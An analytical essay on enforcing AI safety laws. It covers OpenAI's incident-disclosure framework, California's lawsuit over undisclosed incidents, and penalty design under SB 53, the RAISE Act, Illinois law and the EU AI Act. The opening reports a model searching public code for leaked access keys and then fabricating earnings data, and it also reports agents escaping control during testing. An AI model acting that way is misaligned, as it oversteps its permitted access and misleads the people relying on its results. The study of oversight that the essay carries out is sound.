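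On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models act against its intentions. An incident need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern to qualify, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). This would make it harder for OpenAI to reuse its explanation for the wiki episode. Fried and Sabin report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that any employee may flag a case. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally involve third parties, will take longer.

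OpenAI still decides which cases to investigate and how quickly. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders make the first decision. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company. The slowest track also covers the cases outsiders may most need to know about, because their own systems may be involved.

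OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with the framework. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, eleven months before the disclosure. None had significant consequences, according to AFP. That resembles the pattern in environmental self-reports. But OpenAI had said that this first set did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents, so the lack of serious ones is weak evidence that the company was hiding them.

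California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to his office that there had been more than 80. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

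OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes another statement, in which OpenAI cited its published technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort".

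If the two figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew of. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the larger figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to investigators and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial or still under investigation. To judge the gap, a court would need a list of the undisclosed incidents, with the date OpenAI discovered each one and its reason for not publishing it.

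The state's claims rest on California's unfair competition law, which bans misleading and unfair business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. But a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer qualifies only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 incidents may therefore have fallen outside the reporting requirement.

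Bonta's office obtained the larger figure after serving a subpoena and used it against OpenAI. Other developers may conclude that admitting incidents to investigators invites a lawsuit, or that publishing them all before anyone asks is safer. Their choice may depend on how the court treats OpenAI's partial disclosures. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but no court has yet ruled on them.

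## Penalties for small breaches

If California wins its suit against OpenAI, it can ask the court for $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for one violation but heavy for many thousands. Any penalty for a small, deniable breach is similarly hard to set. Only a large penalty will deter a breach that is hard to detect, but a large penalty seems unfair when the breach does little harm.

Suppose a developer saves $200,000 by giving a model ten attempts at a dangerous task when the rule requires fifty. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the penalty must exceed $10 million, or 50 times what the developer saved, to deter this.

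### Is a penalty of 50 times the gain fair?

If a breach gains a developer $200,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty must be $10 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain. With any smaller penalty, breaching the rule is profitable on average, and developers that follow it are at a disadvantage to those that don't. With a $10 million penalty, offenders pay only about what they gained over many breaches. A developer also knows the penalty in advance and can avoid it by complying.

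No offender actually pays that average. If 100 developers cut their attempts in this way, two pay $10 million each and 98 pay nothing, although they all did the same thing. The penalty for those two is so large because the enforcement body detects so few breaches. A developer that complied also loses $10 million if the body wrongly finds it in breach. Panels may also be less willing to convict when the penalty is severe.

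The inequality shrinks when companies break the rule often. If each of the 100 developers cut its attempts in 50 tests, they would pay an average of one penalty each, though about 36 of them would still pay nothing. A company can also spread a loss among its shareholders, unlike an employee who loses her career. Fairness is therefore a stronger objection to severe penalties for individuals than to severe fines for large companies.

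### Marginal deterrence

Apart from fairness, one reason to keep penalties for small offences low is to deter larger ones. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Penalties should therefore rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that an offender always has something to lose by going further. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

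Suppose a developer could gain $2 million by skipping one test, or $11 million by skipping them all. The enforcement body would prove the small breach 5 per cent of the time and the large one, which leaves more traces, 10 per cent of the time. The law limits any penalty to $100 million. If both breaches carry the maximum, the developer would lose $3 million on average from the small one and make $1 million from the large one, so it skips every test. If the penalty for the small breach is only $10 million, the developer would make $1.5 million on average from that breach, so it skips only one test.

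By setting the lower penalty, the body gives up on preventing the small breach, which makes sense here only because the maximum penalty cannot deter the large one. If the maximum were $120 million, the large breach would lose money. The body could then set a penalty of more than $40 million for the small breach and deter both.

A developer that has already skipped a test faces a similar choice between keeping the records and deleting them. If skipping the test carries the maximum penalty, deleting the records adds no further penalty and lowers the chance of detection. The law therefore needs to set the penalty for skipping a test below the maximum, so that concealment can carry an additional penalty.

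### Graduated enforcement

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator should adjust its response to how a company behaves after a breach. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

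Ayres and Braithwaite thought that many companies comply willingly when a regulator treats them as trustworthy, and that punishing them first breeds resentment and legal resistance. The threat of the most severe penalties also makes persuasion more effective, because the company knows that refusal could lead to them. This approach requires the company and the regulator to deal with each other repeatedly. The regulator must be able to tell whether the company has corrected its conduct, and the company must believe that the regulator would impose the most severe penalties. That belief may be weak if the government depends on the company's models.

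The EU's enforcement of its AI rules resembles such a pyramid. According to Mondaq, the companies that received requests about missing training-data summaries had not joined informal compliance talks. If their answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

Graduated enforcement works badly when the regulator misses the early breaches. Suppose a developer gains $2 million from a breach at every release. The regulator issues a warning for the first breach it detects, a $10 million fine for the second, and exclusion from the market for the third. If the regulator detects half of the breaches, exclusion comes after an average of six releases, or two years at three releases a year. If it detects 5 per cent, the developer has gained an average of $40 million by its first warning, and exclusion comes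 after an average of 60 releases, or 20 years.

The regulator could combine the warning with closer inspection, as in Harrington's model. If that raised the chance of detection to 50 per cent, exclusion would come about four releases after the warning, but the developer would still keep its first $40 million. A developer that apologises and offers a plausible excuse each time is also hard to distinguish from a cooperative one, which the regulator should treat gently. The regulator therefore has to compare a developer's excuses across cases.

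### When a small fine becomes a price

A mild first penalty can also make breaches more common. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents picked up their children late and teachers had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels, roughly $3, for being at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

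Lateness increased at the centres with the fine and settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed high when those centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) offers two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teachers until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. They may also have feared some unknown consequence until they learned that the worst outcome was a small fine.

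The experiment is weak evidence about companies. The parents knew the teachers personally, while a company may have less goodwill to lose with a regulator. Teachers also noticed every late parent, so the problem was the size of the fine rather than the chance of detection. The experiment does not show that a large fine would have the same effect.

A small fine could still change an argument inside a company. If an engineer says the law requires a test, a manager who wants to skip it may reply that the fine can't exceed $1 million. The second explanation for the parents' behaviour fits this case well, because managers can infer from a low maximum fine that they have little to fear.

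### What current AI laws allow

Four laws set penalties for developers of advanced models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text of the California law. The other three laws' penalty clauses are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Law | In force | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
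|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, in court |
| Article 101 of the EU's AI Act | August 2026 (enforcement powers) | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

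The three state laws penalise a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. Illinois also penalises failing to hire an independent auditor, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state to require such audits. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays the audits and the duty to follow a framework until 2028. Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement about the company.

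In all three states, penalties below the ceiling depend on the severity of the violation, so a minor breach should cost less than $1 million. The ceiling leaves little room for marginal deterrence. If a court imposed a $100,000 penalty for a late report, the penalty for skipping the test for biological weapons could be at most $900,000 higher for a first violation.

Under SB 53, a false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception helps a developer that wrongly reported which checkpoint it tested, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. In the EU, the Commission must find intent or negligence to impose a fine, so it can fine a careless developer without proving that it swapped the checkpoint on purpose.

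Lawmakers considered much higher penalties. An analysis by the California Legislature records that SB 53's ceiling fell from $10 million to $1 million as the bill progressed. In New York, an amendment cut the ceilings from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computation behind a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the limits at 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose computation cost $1 billion, the limit for a first violation would have been $100 million.

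### A breach worth $10 million

Suppose a breach lets a developer release an important model sooner and earns it $10 million. A single penalty of $1 million cannot deter the breach even if detection is certain. If the state could also take back the gain, a developer that was caught would lose $11 million, but the breach would still pay unless the chance of detection was above 91 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, a $1 million penalty alone deters only breaches worth less than $50,000.

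The EU's ceiling is much higher for a large developer. One with a turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum fine of $600 million, which deters the $10 million breach if the chance of detection is above about 1.7 per cent. The ceiling is €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million, so a small company can face a fine worth much more than 3 per cent of its turnover.

The Commission may be unable to use most of that range for a minor breach. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter the $10 million breach. If the Commission thinks only $6 million is proportionate, even certain detection would not deter the breach. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine,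 so it may have to choose between a proportionate fine and a dissuasive one.

### How to count violations

The total also depends on what counts as one violation. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, Forlini reports that the Midas Project alleges at least three violations, based on three model releases. A prosecutor who counted the framework's four risk categories separately for each release would have 12.

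The table applies different ways of counting violations to a breach worth $10 million in total, assuming that the enforcement body can prove either all of them or none. It includes the daily fines in RAISE Act 2.0, a New York proposal.

| Way of counting | Maximum penalty | Deters if the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| California: one violation | $1 million | Never |
| California: one for each of three models | $3 million | Never |
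| California: one for each of four categories in three models | $12 million | 83% |
| New York: the same 12, with $3 million for each after the first | $34 million | 29% |
| RAISE Act 2.0: a first violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 33% |
| RAISE Act 2.0: a later violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | 11% |
| EU: 3 per cent of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 1.7% |

The New York figure holds only if violations in the same case count as "subsequent" ones. If a court required an earlier finding against the developer, the maximum would be $12 million, as in California.

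Counting violations by test or category helps marginal deterrence because each additional skipped test adds to the penalty, whereas counting by model makes the penalty the same for one skipped test as for twenty. But counting by test or category also lets a prosecutor split one mistake into many violations. If a faulty script affected 12 evaluations, the developer could owe 12 penalties.

Daily fines grow while a breach stays hidden, which partly makes up for the low chance of detection. A first violation lasting a year could cost $365 million under RAISE Act 2.0, enough to deter the $10 million breach at a 2.7 per cent chance of detection. Daily fines work well for a missing report, which is overdue until the developer publishes it. The length of a breach is less clear for a skipped test, which might end when the developer releases the model, when someone runs the test, or when the developer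 withdraws the model. A file mislabelled by accident could go unnoticed for a year, so a fair rule might start the daily fines only once the developer knew or should have known about the error.

### Bills that are not yet law

Several proposals would raise these penalties or give regulators other powers. PYMNTS describes RAISE Act 2.0. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) covers the federal Frontier Act, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) covers the Senate talks. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes the disclosure measure.

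| Proposal | Penalty or power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York) | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | Proposed |
| Frontier Act (US House) | Civil or criminal penalties; suspension or restriction of AI development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Duty-of-care bill (US Senate) | Testing by government auditors; possibly a power to block releases, subject to challenge in court | Under negotiation in mid-September 2026 |
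| Disclosure measure (US Senate) | Enforcement of disclosure duties by the Federal Trade Commission | Senators were promoting it in late September 2026 |

RAISE Act 2.0 would also extend New York's law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. The current law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded company with few customers can be exempt.

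The federal proposals are unlikely to become law. Reuters reports that President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. The Senate negotiators were also considering stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some of the risks. If that passed, a developer might no longer face the state penalties, and the effect on deterrence would depend on what replaced them.

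### Penalties other than fines

Closer audits are suitable when the evidence is suspicious but inconclusive. In the earlier example, when breaches were rare, only 38 per cent of the releases flagged by the statistical test involved breaches. If the body fined 100 flagged developers $40 million each, it would wrongly take almost $2.5 billion from the 62 innocent ones. Auditing all 100 at $1 million each would cost the innocent developers $62 million in total and help identify the 38 that broke the rules. An audit costs far too little to deter a valuable breach alone, but it raises the chance of detecting the next one.

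Many breaches are meant to gain time, and delaying a release takes that time away, just as the FIA cut Red Bull's testing allowance after the team overspent. If a developer gains a week by skipping a test, a regulator could delay its next model by ten weeks. Assuming a week is worth the same for both models, the developer would lose on average from the breach if the chance of detection was above 10 per cent. But the delay would also affect customers, and the developer might keep using the model internally.

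Publishing a breach is inexpensive for the regulator and warns customers, investors and other developers. The Illinois bill requires a developer to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The report must describe any material departure from the rules and the reason for it. The regulator cannot control how severe this penalty is, because customers may ignore a serious breach or overreact to a trivial one. Publishing a mistaken accusation also harms an innocent developer, and a later correction may not repair the damage, so publication should come only after a breach has been found.

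Personal certification targets the executives who make the decisions. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a company's filings. An executive who signs a statement that testers used the final version of a model can't later claim that nobody asked her about it. In the earlier example, an executive expected to gain $98,000 from a breach after subtracting her share of the company's expected penalty. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, a further personal loss of more than $1.96 million would deter her, and a ban from senior jobs could easily cost her that much. But she may make her staff certify the facts to her and then blame them. She may also agree to sign only vague statements.

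Losing access to a market is the most severe of these penalties. If a developer makes a fifth of its $20 billion turnover in the EU, a one-month restriction on all its models would cost it about $333 million in sales. That would deter the $10 million breach at a 3 per cent chance of detection, if the regulator would impose the restriction. The regulator probably would not do so over a missing test log, because businesses that depend on the models would lose them too. The threat is more believable against a developer that has ignored several orders to correct its conduct.

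### When the offender is a state

States usually cannot fine each other, so an agreement between them to limit AI training would need other responses to breaches. The American strategist Fred Charles Iklé argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the risk of discovery does not by itself deter a state from breaching an arms control agreement. He argued that a state is deterred only if it expects to lose more from the other side's reaction than it gains from the breach.

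Responding to a breach is a political decision, and a government can find many reasons to avoid it. The evidence may be ambiguous, and the offender will offer an innocent explanation. Voters may not want to pay for new weapons, and leaders may hope to save the agreement. Iklé drew on the years between the world wars, when Britain was slow to respond to German rearmament that broke the Treaty of Versailles.

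Small breaches are especially likely to go unanswered, because the obvious response, leaving the agreement, can cost the injured state far more than the breach. Suppose a state values a limit on training compute at $50 billion a year, and a rival exceeds the limit by 3 per cent, which harms the state by $500 million. Leaving would cost the state 100 times as much as the breach. Even 20 such breaches a year would do only $10 billion of harm, so the state would still prefer to stay. If the rival knows this, the threat to leave does not deter it from any of these breaches.

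The states could agree on smaller responses in advance. The agreement might deduct ten times the excess from the offender's next allowance, or let the other side exceed its own limit by the same 3 per cent. The World Trade Organization similarly allows a state that wins a dispute to raise trade barriers in proportion to the harm it suffered. An offender can ignore a deduction, but it cannot stop the other side from matching its excess. However, matching increases the total amount of training, which the agreement was meant to limit. If the accusation was wrong, the accused state will also see the response as the first real breach.
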